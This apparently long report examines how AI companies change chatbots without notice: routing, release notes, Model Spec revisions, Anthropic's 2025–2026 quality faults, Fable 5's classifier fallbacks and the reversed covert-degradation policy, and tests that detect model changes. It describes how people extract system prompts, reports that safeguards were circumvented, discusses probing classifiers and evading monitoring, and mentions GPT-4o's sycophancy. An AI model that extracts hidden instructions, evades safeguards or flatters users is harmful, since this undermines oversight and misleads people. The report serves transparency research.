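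The model release notes first covered this kind of routing on October 3, six days after the discovery. OpenAI wrote there that it had trained GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did. It would now send such conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or a model without reasoning. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, reported that the new version gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory responses, after work with more than 170 mental health experts. These figures measure the quality of the replies, but not how often ChatGPT overrode users' choice of model or how often it did so unnecessarily.

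A published prompt would not have contained the routing rule, because the router chooses a model before any model receives the prompt. An archive like Anthropic's, with a separate page for each model, might at least have shown that the safety model existed.

### OpenAI's release notes since the promise

OpenAI now keeps two sets of notes about ChatGPT. The *ChatGPT release notes* list product features, such as switching between two accounts on a phone, and the model release notes cover new models, retirements and changes in behavior. The model notes can be quite specific about tone. In a March 2026 entry, OpenAI promised fewer teasers like "You'll never believe…" from GPT-5.3 Instant. The model notes also cover some routing. In another entry that month, OpenAI explained which smaller model takes over when a subscriber reaches the usage limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

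OpenAI has only sometimes kept its promise to communicate about every update. On June 6, 2025, five weeks after making that promise, the company wrote that it was withdrawing a snapshot (one fixed version) of its o4-mini model because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier, but the model release notes have no entry for that deployment, so anyone relying on them learned of the update only when OpenAI withdrew it.

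A longer delay followed in January 2026. On January 10, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking works on an answer at its Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. It also reduced the Extended setting by accident. OpenAI disclosed both changes in an entry dated February 4, when it corrected the mistake. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended got less thinking time than they had asked for, and if they suspected that the answers had become worse, they could not have confirmed it from the notes.

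OpenAI has not consistently kept its promise to explain known limitations either. A June 2025 entry on voice conversations warns of odd sounds that resemble advertisements or background music. But the entries for updates to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May describe improvements in style and accuracy without listing any known weaknesses in the new replies.

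The dates on the notes may also need checking. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an independent copy of the page, records when its software first detected each entry. It detected one entry dated October 29, 2026, that day, but did not detect another with the same date until November 6. OpenAI may have added the second entry late, or Releasebot may have missed it at first.

OpenAI sometimes publishes more detail elsewhere. Its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reported that on a set of financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68 percent less common with the new Sol model than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The test was internal, but outsiders can challenge a figure like this, unlike a promise of more accurate answers.

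### The Model Spec and its changelog

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI put its rulebook for model behavior in the public domain and said it would publish new versions on GitHub but would no longer write a blog post about every update. The Spec has its own changelog, and anyone can compare two versions line by line.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, did this for the version of October 29, 2026, which reorganized the document around five values. The results show how much detail a summary can lose. OpenAI wrote in its release note that it had revised the guidance on "controlling and communicating side effects", meaning the unintended results of actions a model takes on someone's behalf. The Spec's changelog recorded that this guidance had become a "user-level principle". Mowshowitz added that it had previously been at the root level, so users could not override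 it before but now can by saying so. He was sorry about the change, although when he consulted a Claude model, its answer was that the change made no practical difference.

OpenAI also mentioned in the release note that it had retired most of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz found that this included sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, though parts of them survive elsewhere in the document. He objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Readers could not have debated this point from the release note alone.

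The changelog records changes in what OpenAI intends, and the models may change at other times or not at all. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version and that it was still testing ways to teach them the values. OpenAI had written in March 2026 that it usually aims the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. A user who reads about a new rule therefore cannot assume that ChatGPT follows it yet.

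A model's behavior can also depart from a rule that has not changed. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when the update made GPT-4o sycophantic. Still, the rule gave critics a standard to cite and made it hard for OpenAI to defend the flattery as a new personality that some users disliked. Since March 2026, the company has also published a set of test scenarios based on the Spec, so outsiders can check whether its models follow parts of the Spec.

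### A release note compared with a line-by-line prompt comparison

On October 29, 2026, the same day as the new Spec, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make its replies more concise and reduce "overly flattering language". The release note, which Releasebot copied, is much better than the one from April 2025 because it names the behavior plainly and specifies who gets the update. The update applies to free users, users of the cheaper Go plan and people who have not signed in. On the Plus and Pro plans, it applies only to the model that takes over when a subscriber reaches the message limit.

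Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 changed at about the same time, and a reader can compare the versions of October 30 and November 9. The two kinds of record give users different information:

| | GPT-6 release note | Opus 5 prompt comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | Stated | Readers infer it from the text |
| Exact wording of any new instruction | Missing | Included |
| Part of the product that changed | Not stated | The core system prompt |
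| Who is affected | Listed by plan | Some chats in the Claude apps |
| Reason for the change | Not stated | Not stated |
| Measured effect | Missing | Missing |

The release note is more useful to an ordinary subscriber than a published prompt. A Plus user who thinks ChatGPT has become colder can learn in a few seconds that OpenAI did not change the main GPT-6 model on that plan. Someone comparing prompts has to read several thousand words and guess how a new sentence will affect ChatGPT's behavior.

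The prompt comparison is better for testing because Opus 5's new voting rules are specific enough to check. "More concise" is hard to test without the old version, and a user cannot tell from the release note how much flattery OpenAI considers excessive. But a release note can describe a change to the weights or to routing, which a prompt comparison would not show.

Companies could both describe a change to a system prompt and publish the text. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI added a changelog entry called "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", writing that GPT-5.2 Instant would be more conversational and better at adapting its tone. The title indicates that OpenAI made this change by editing the system prompt, but the entry did not include the prompt's text. Including the old and new instructions would have taken little effort and let readers compare them with the stated aim.

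### Leaked prompts as a substitute

People who want to read ChatGPT's instructions usually have to get them from ChatGPT. The model can often copy out its system prompt when asked to repeat everything before the first question. If it refuses, people reword the request or ask for one section at a time. They may then repeat the request in new conversations to check that the prompt is real, since an invented one would probably differ slightly each time. The method's success depends partly on how the company trained the model. OpenAI's Spec includes guidance on keeping system messages confidential, and the company clarified that guidance in September 2025.

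Even an accurate leak proves at most what the prompt contained when someone extracted it, which may be days after an edit. In April 2025, comparing a copy of ChatGPT's prompt from the Wednesday before the update with one from the following Monday would have revealed a new sentence about flattery, but not whether OpenAI had added it with the update on Thursday or as a repair on Sunday night. A dated official record would have shown when OpenAI added it.

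Two leaks can also differ even if nobody edited the prompt, because a company may give different instructions to free users and subscribers, or to people in an experiment. The model may also leave out a passage or repeat an old leak it found on the web, as may have happened with Grok 4 Heavy. Repeating the request does not rule out an old leak, because the model could find the same wrong text each time.

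A company can also decline to confirm a leaked prompt, but it has to acknowledge one it published. Jess Asato's lawyers could quote xAI's instructions in their claim because xAI had released them. If the prompt had been leaked, they would first have had to persuade the court that it was genuine.

Leaks sometimes include material that official records omit, such as the tool instructions missing from Anthropic's archive. But they are most useful when there is an official text to compare them with, and there isn't one for ChatGPT. This makes it harder for outsiders to check one of OpenAI's firmest commitments, its pledge in the Spec that in its own products, including ChatGPT, it will never use system messages "to intentionally compromise objectivity". An instruction to ignore critical sources about a particular person, like the one an xAI employee gave Grok in February 2025, would presumably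 break that pledge, but the public would have to learn of it through a leak.

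## Claude's quality faults and safety fallbacks: changes behind a published prompt

In 2025 and 2026, users also noticed changes in Claude that Anthropic's published prompts could not explain. Some came from faults in Anthropic's servers or in Claude Code, its programming tool, and others from classifiers the company had added on purpose.

### Three server faults in August 2025

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that Willison (2024) quoted, that he could not see how, because every server loaded the same file of weights and ran the same software, so there was nowhere that "drift could happen". By the summer of 2025, Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of chips, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and each needed its own adjustments. Claude's answers then did get worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem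 of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that run the model, not to the weights.

The first bug was in routing. Anthropic was preparing servers for conversations of up to a million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. From August 5, its system mistakenly sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to those servers, and the answers were worse. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong place. The share peaked at 16 percent in one hour on August 31, a figure that InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reported.

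These percentages understate the problem for some users because the routing was "sticky". Once a message had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. Anthropic estimated that about 30 percent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was rare for customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services. It peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

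The second bug corrupted the output. To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one of the likely ones. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its servers with Google chips, which occasionally caused a token that made no sense to get a high probability. Some people who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some programmers got code with obvious errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

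The third bug affected how the software picked tokens. It used a fast approximation to find the most probable ones, and engineers had added a workaround in December 2024 because the most probable token sometimes went missing. In late August 2025 they rewrote this part of the code and, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) that sometimes made the approximation return the wrong tokens. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not publish the share of traffic affected by this bug or by the corrupted output.

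None of the three faults involved the system prompt, so Anthropic's archive could not have explained Thai characters in an English answer.

### Five weeks from the first fault to a confirmation

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating late in the month, when the complaints became more frequent and persisted. Anthropic confirmed two of the bugs in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 9, five weeks after the misrouting began and several days after it had fixed both on its own services. The entry gave dates and models but no causes, and described the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests as a small percentage. Anthropic did not disclose the 16 percent peak until its postmortem on September 17. It finished the routing fix on Bedrock the next day, according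 to FAUN.dev's timeline.

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its overall score can stay normal. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random inconsistency. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, so they could not easily study bad answers that users had not sent them. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

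When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic's staff did not connect them to that day's change in how the company spread work across servers. A public log of server changes could have let outsiders try to match the changes to the dates when users noticed worse answers. But the log would be very long, and most of the changes in it would not affect anyone's answers. Anthropic instead promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

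Anthropic also denied a common suspicion, writing that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders cannot check this, but the postmortem makes it more believable because it gives specific causes for the symptoms people had reported. Willison was glad Anthropic had published so much detail.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Similar complaints returned in March 2026, this time mainly from programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, again identified three causes. All three were in the product around the model, and one was an edit to the system prompt.

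| Change | In effect (2026) | Measured effect | Notice at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests, no figure | Message inside Claude Code |
| Caching bug that deleted Claude's reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | No figure | None mentioned |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | 3 percent drop on one evaluation | None mentioned |

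Reasoning effort determines how long Claude thinks before it acts. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a message to users. When people complained, Anthropic added reminders that they could change the setting, but most left it alone. Anthropic then restored high as the default. Telling users about the change was not enough to protect them from it, because few people change a default even when they dislike the results.

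Anthropic introduced the caching bug while trying to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can use it at the next step. It also caches the conversation, storing a processed copy so the next request costs less. That copy would be gone anyway after an hour without activity, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. But a bug made Claude Code delete it again at every later step. Claude continued to edit files with less and less record of why it had started, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The repeated deletions also made the cached copies useless, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits unusually fast.

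This code had passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made the bug hard to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find it. As with OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025, the fault reached users even though employees had followed the review process.

The last change was to the prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so when Anthropic released it on April 16, the company added an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep most final replies under 100 words. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. After the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of these, the instruction had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3 percent. Anthropic wrote that the instruction did harm in combination with other prompt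 changes. It did not quote those changes or name the evaluation, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the test.

Anthropic's public archive did not include the edit when the company made it, because the archive covers only the Claude chat apps. If Anthropic had also published Claude Code's prompt, a programmer who noticed worse results on April 17 could have found the new line and tested Claude with and without it. But the line could not have caused the problems users reported in March, six weeks before it was added. A reader who found it might have blamed it for all the problems, much as reporters blamed the visible line in Grok's prompt in July 2025.

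Outsiders produced their own evidence before there was an official explanation. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's postmortem does not verify all her claims, but it describes similar symptoms. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", though the models themselves were not to blame.

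Goldman (2026) later wrote in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had rolled out the Claude Code changes quietly. That is a reasonable description of the prompt edit but not of the effort change, which the company had announced. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the public version, but it did not promise to publish the prompt. It also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and opened an X account to explain product decisions.

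### Requests that Fable 5 passes to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers designed to stop it from answering some requests, which a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would handle instead. At launch, Anthropic named three subjects that would trigger the classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one).

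Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing the model, explains how this works for cybersecurity. A small program called a probe reads Fable's internal activity during every request. If the probe detects something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a second classifier, which is a separate language model. The two results together determine whether the request is blocked. When a request is blocked in the apps, Opus answers automatically. Companies that use the API get a refusal that includes the category of the reason, unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

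App users see a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. OpenAI provided no such label when it began rerouting emotional messages in September 2025. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats. A sentence in an attached document can therefore trigger a fallback even if the user's question is innocent, and the label does not show which sentence triggered it.

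Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Biologists would have triggered them more often, because at launch Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus. Security researchers had trouble too. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", and reported Matt Suiche's complaint that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

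The fallbacks also made Fable harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that they lowered Fable's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93 percent to 56 percent. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate for tasks diverted to Opus was 17.6 percent. Removing the classifiers would keep a test from measuring a mixture of two models, but it would then measure a model the public cannot use. Either result can be useful, but only if the tester reports which system produced it.

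### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had a fourth safeguard, against work on building advanced language models. Here Anthropic did not switch models or notify the user. In a passage that Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, copied from the 319-page system card, the company wrote that it would make Claude less effective by one of several methods:

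- It could modify the prompt.
- It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes.
- It could use a small amount of extra training to create an altered version of the model.

The first method matters especially to anyone who relies on published prompts, because Anthropic could have changed the text Fable received without changing the version on its website.

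Anthropic expected the practice to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. It disclosed the practice on launch day, so this was not strictly a silent update. But a researcher who got a poor answer about training infrastructure could not know whether Fable had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had intervened.

The policy angered AI researchers. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion", Goldman reported, and the policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would still use its best model for its own research while denying that help to others. Showing a notice addresses Lambert's complaint about secrecy, but it leaves in place the restriction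 that Howard objected to.

Anthropic reversed the policy about a day after the launch. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced its explanation. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", the company wrote, adding that this takes time. It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let it launch quickly with few false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake). Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff. It would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and a spokesperson warned that the change might cause more false positives.

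The reasoning about probing is sound, since it is harder to learn a safeguard's limits without knowing when it has acted. But a hidden safeguard can also mislead people who have done nothing wrong. They may publish a result or abandon an approach because of advice that Anthropic deliberately made worse. A visible block would only waste some of their time.

A June 11 entry in the system card's changelog records that Anthropic had changed the safeguard and lists the rewritten sections, but it does not reproduce the old passage. To find out what Anthropic first planned, readers have to rely on copies like Willison's.

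### Announced changes to the classifiers

Anthropic has announced later classifier changes more openly. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which announced the model's return, disclosed a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine programming. A programmer whose requests began to fail in July could find a likely reason in that post, but not in the system prompt.

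In August Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates allowed from blocked content. They consulted experts, used the rules to create new training examples, and retrained the classifier on those examples. In tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable could now help with questions about symptoms or lab results, while requests on subjects such as virology and drug design still went to Opus. Anthropic described the new rules but did not publish them.

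By autumn, other models had similar safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes some biology questions to Opus 5, and both models refuse outright any attempts to extract their internal reasoning. Anthropic says it is also working to consider "account trust signals". It does not list these signals, so two people could send the same request and get answers from different models without knowing why.

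### How much to disclose about a classifier

Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, but not the full rules of its classifiers or their thresholds, the scores above which they block a request. In its July description of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, the company wrote that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a security risk because the prompts are already public.

The argument that disclosure helps attackers is stronger for classifiers than for prompts, because someone who knew exactly where a classifier draws the line could reword a dangerous request to fall just below it. Anthropic trains its biology classifier on examples made from written rules, so an attacker with those rules could probably train a rough copy and practice on it without sending Anthropic requests that might get their account banned. The UK's AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get past Fable's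 cybersecurity safeguards with single questions, and about two more days for some tasks with several steps. Knowing the exact rules would presumably shorten that work.

Secrecy only slows attackers down, though, because they can see from every visible fallback that an attempt has failed. Anthropic accepted this when it made the fourth safeguard visible. To make probing more expensive, it charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything.

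Anthropic can disclose much about its classifiers without revealing the exact boundary between what they block and what they allow. Its July description lists dozens of activities by category. The classifiers are meant to block writing ransomware and, for now, penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. They are meant to allow debugging and malware analysis. An attacker gains little from learning that Anthropic wants to block ransomware, while a security team can use the list to decide whether Fable is worth buying. Anthropic can also safely reveal that a classifier exists and what it is for, since users learn both from the first fallback notice anyway.

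Publishing the date of a change is also fairly harmless. It might prompt attackers to retry old techniques, but they can do that any day anyway. The date helps ordinary users tell a classifier change from a fault in the model. Anthropic's help page for Fable gives the date of the August biology update but no dates for the other three categories. A single changelog for all classifiers would be easy to add and would save users from searching through blog posts and help pages.

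Error rates are the largest gap in what Anthropic discloses. Without the starting number, nobody can work out how many biology fallbacks remain after the 85 percent reduction. That figure also covers all biology fallbacks, not just the mistaken ones. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests, but gave no figure. It also says on its help page that false positives are rarest in biology, distillation and language-model development, again without numbers. Those are the categories in which it charges for requests blocked before a reply, so customers pay for some of the classifiers' mistakes without knowing how common they are.

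Anthropic could measure false positives on a fixed set of harmless questions and publish the rate for each category after every update. This would reveal little about how to get a harmful request through. The share of harmful requests that the classifier misses is more sensitive, because a high figure would encourage attacks, but Anthropic could share it with government testers, who already examine its safeguards. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the classifiers from before and after the June change and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The test results are not public.

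## Checking published records against the running system

Anyone who reads Anthropic's prompt archive, OpenAI's release notes or xAI's repository has to trust that the record matches the live product. In July 2025 xAI's public files did not match the instructions Grok was receiving, and outsiders learned this only when xAI told them. Researchers have measured how much of this checking outsiders can do themselves and built tests that detect some changes without a company's help.

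### What companies disclose after release

Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 paper includes a Silent Updates Scorecard for nine developers that sell access to their models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The scorecard's 29 questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. The paper also applies four separate questions to seven hosts, which are companies such as Amazon that run other developers' models on their own servers.

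One person scored all the companies and recorded a passage from a public document or API response for every score. A co-author then audited the evidence but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how closely two scorers would have agreed. A zero means the scorer found no public evidence of a practice, though the company may still follow it internally.

The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, though Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study. Cohere scored 22, but two questions did not apply to it because it has no consumer chatbot. It earned 62.9 percent of the points available to it, slightly more than OpenAI's 62.2 percent.

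Eight of the nine developers keep a public changelog, but these record new models and prices much more reliably than changes to existing models. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document how a particular version's behavior changed, and only two point out changes that affect safety. None of the seven developers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using.

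A company can also reassign an alias, a name that customers use to call a model, to a new version. Only two developers publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for 19 months while its changelog recorded ten releases under it. Software that used the name throughout would have received answers from a series of different models.

The scorecard's most important finding is that no developer lets an outsider connect a live API response to the safety evaluation of the version that produced it. For instance, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI does not specify in the report which snapshot it tested. Anthropic came closest, writing that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of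 its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Even matching names would not prove which version produced a response, because the name in an API response is only what the company's server reports.

None of the questions covers whether a company publishes its system prompts. Abraham and Bucknall left out prompt content because outsiders cannot inspect the prompts that live products use. OpenAI therefore leads the table without publishing ChatGPT's prompt, and Anthropic gets no credit for its archive. The scores are best read as measuring how well companies document versions of their models.

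Companies can also discourage outside testing. Cohere's terms of use prohibit benchmarking, and five other developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, have clauses about competing products that could be read to prohibit it too. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight.

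### Three triggers for disclosure

Rules and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining one. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these words with three triggers:

- **Capability:** if a change moves the system's results on a set of tests past a threshold, clearly alters what it refuses, or gives it a new dangerous ability, the company repeats its safety evaluation in full.
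- **Drift:** if the system's answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold, the company updates its documentation.
- **Component:** if the company changes a system prompt, classifier, routing rule, tool or similar part, it discloses the change in a log within a fixed period.

The component trigger would have applied when OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026, and when Anthropic limited the length of Claude Code's replies that April. That trigger does not depend on anyone noticing an effect. The drift trigger is better suited to faults like Anthropic's misrouted requests of August 2025, since a company can't log a change it doesn't know it made.

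The paper leaves the thresholds to be negotiated. If companies know the tests in advance, they may keep their systems steady on those tests while behavior changes elsewhere, so the paper suggests rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders secret tests. Under the component trigger, outsiders usually can't tell whether a company's log is complete because they can't see when it has edited a classifier or a prompt.

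### How a change shows in the next word

Some APIs return, along with the reply, the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, as logarithms. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to monitor models cheaply. The paper's software sends a model the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log probabilities returned.

The figures wobble even when nobody has changed anything, partly because a server processes several customers' requests together and successive requests may go to different chips. The test therefore compares averages. Suppose a tester sends the letter three times on Monday and three times on Tuesday and gets these invented results for three possible tokens:

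| Next token | Probability on Monday | Average log on Monday | Probability on Tuesday | Average log on Tuesday | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "y" | 60% | −0.51 | 45% | −0.80 | 0.29 |
| "=" | 20% | −1.61 | 30% | −1.20 | 0.41 |
| "The" | 10% | −2.30 | 12% | −2.12 | 0.18 |

The most likely token is "y" on both days, so someone who looked only at the replies might not notice a difference. But the average of the three gaps is 0.29, which could be a real change or ordinary variation.

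To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the tester pools all six results, splits them into two groups of three, and recalculates the average gap. There are 20 possible splits. If Monday's figures for each token do not overlap with Tuesday's, only two splits produce a gap as large as the real one: the true split, and the same split with the days swapped. A gap that large would appear by chance one time in ten, so it is weak evidence. With ten results from each day, there are 184,756 splits and still only two match, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. In practice, the software tries a random selection of splits.

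Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models with public weights. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 at telling altered models from the originals, compared with 0.878 for repeating a set of 100 algebra questions. It could detect a single step of further training. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring for a year would cost about 14 cents with the single letter and $332 with the algebra questions.

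They then checked 189 endpoints, which are addresses where a company serves a particular model, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This surprised them because people may expect a public model to stay the same wherever it runs. The 34 cases show that hosts often change how they serve public models. Only 37 of the endpoints belonged to OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, and most of the rest belonged to companies that mainly host open-weight models, so the results don't show that closed models are much more stable.

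A change counted as suspected only if the average gap exceeded 1.0 and was far above the endpoint's usual variation, so the invented example would not have qualified. The count probably misses smaller changes, so the 19 OpenAI endpoints with no detected change may still have changed.

The researchers asked four companies to confirm earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

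### Comparing whole replies

An earlier method works without probabilities. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected many replies to the same prompts from a host and from a copy of the model they ran themselves. Their test counts the positions where two replies have the same text. If replies from the same source tend to match at more positions than replies from different sources, the host is probably serving something different from the original.

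In trials with ten replies per prompt, the test detected typical alterations, such as storing the weights at lower precision, about 77 percent of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

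Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test, so the company has a possible connection to the result. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the research before publication. The code is public, so others can repeat the comparison.

The method is strongest for open-weight models because published weights, such as Meta's, give outsiders an independent reference to compare an endpoint against. With a closed model, outsiders can only compare the endpoint's replies with its earlier ones. This can show that the endpoint changed after a given date, but not whether the earlier version was the one described in the safety report.

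Someone could adapt the method to check a published system prompt. They could send Claude's published prompt and a question through the API, ask the same question in the Claude app, and compare many replies from each. Close agreement would be decent evidence that the published text is in use. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the app adds tool descriptions and other text that Anthropic leaves out of its archive.

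### What a detected change leaves unknown

Neither test identifies the cause of a change. New weights, an edited prompt, different chips or a software update can all shift the probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish them. They argue that companies should disclose any lasting change to a model's output, because any such change can disrupt an experiment or a customer's software. They see the test as an alarm that should lead to a closer investigation.

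The tests can't show whether a change was harmful either. One detected change, at a host called Chutes, left the probabilities the same but altered the text of the tokens attached to them, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts text to tokens. A large gap may therefore come from a trivial change. An instruction that affects only one political subject, such as elections or white farmers in South Africa, may produce only a small gap because the test prompt is just the letter "x".

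Coverage is another limit. When Chauvin and colleagues checked, only 23 percent of working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, returned log probabilities. A company can also recognize the monitoring requests and answer them consistently, or stop accepting such short ones. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. The researchers do not allege that OpenAI did this to avoid monitoring.

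The paper cites Grok's unauthorized edits and faulty update on X as reasons to monitor models, but its method could not have monitored that bot because the bot returned only text. Monitoring Grok's API would not have detected the update behind the July 2025 posts either, since xAI wrote that it affected no other Grok service. API monitoring would also have missed OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o at first, because it reached ChatGPT before the API in April 2025.

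### X's recommendation code

Outsiders might learn more if a company published the software around its models as well as the prompts. For example, in March 2023 X published much of the code for the recommendation system that chooses the posts people see, and Musk said that anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the version that X published in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They recorded a dead end wherever code that the feed uses depended on something missing from the release. They found 13 dead ends, including the models that score posts, the prompts and definitions behind Grok's labels, and the live values of many settings.

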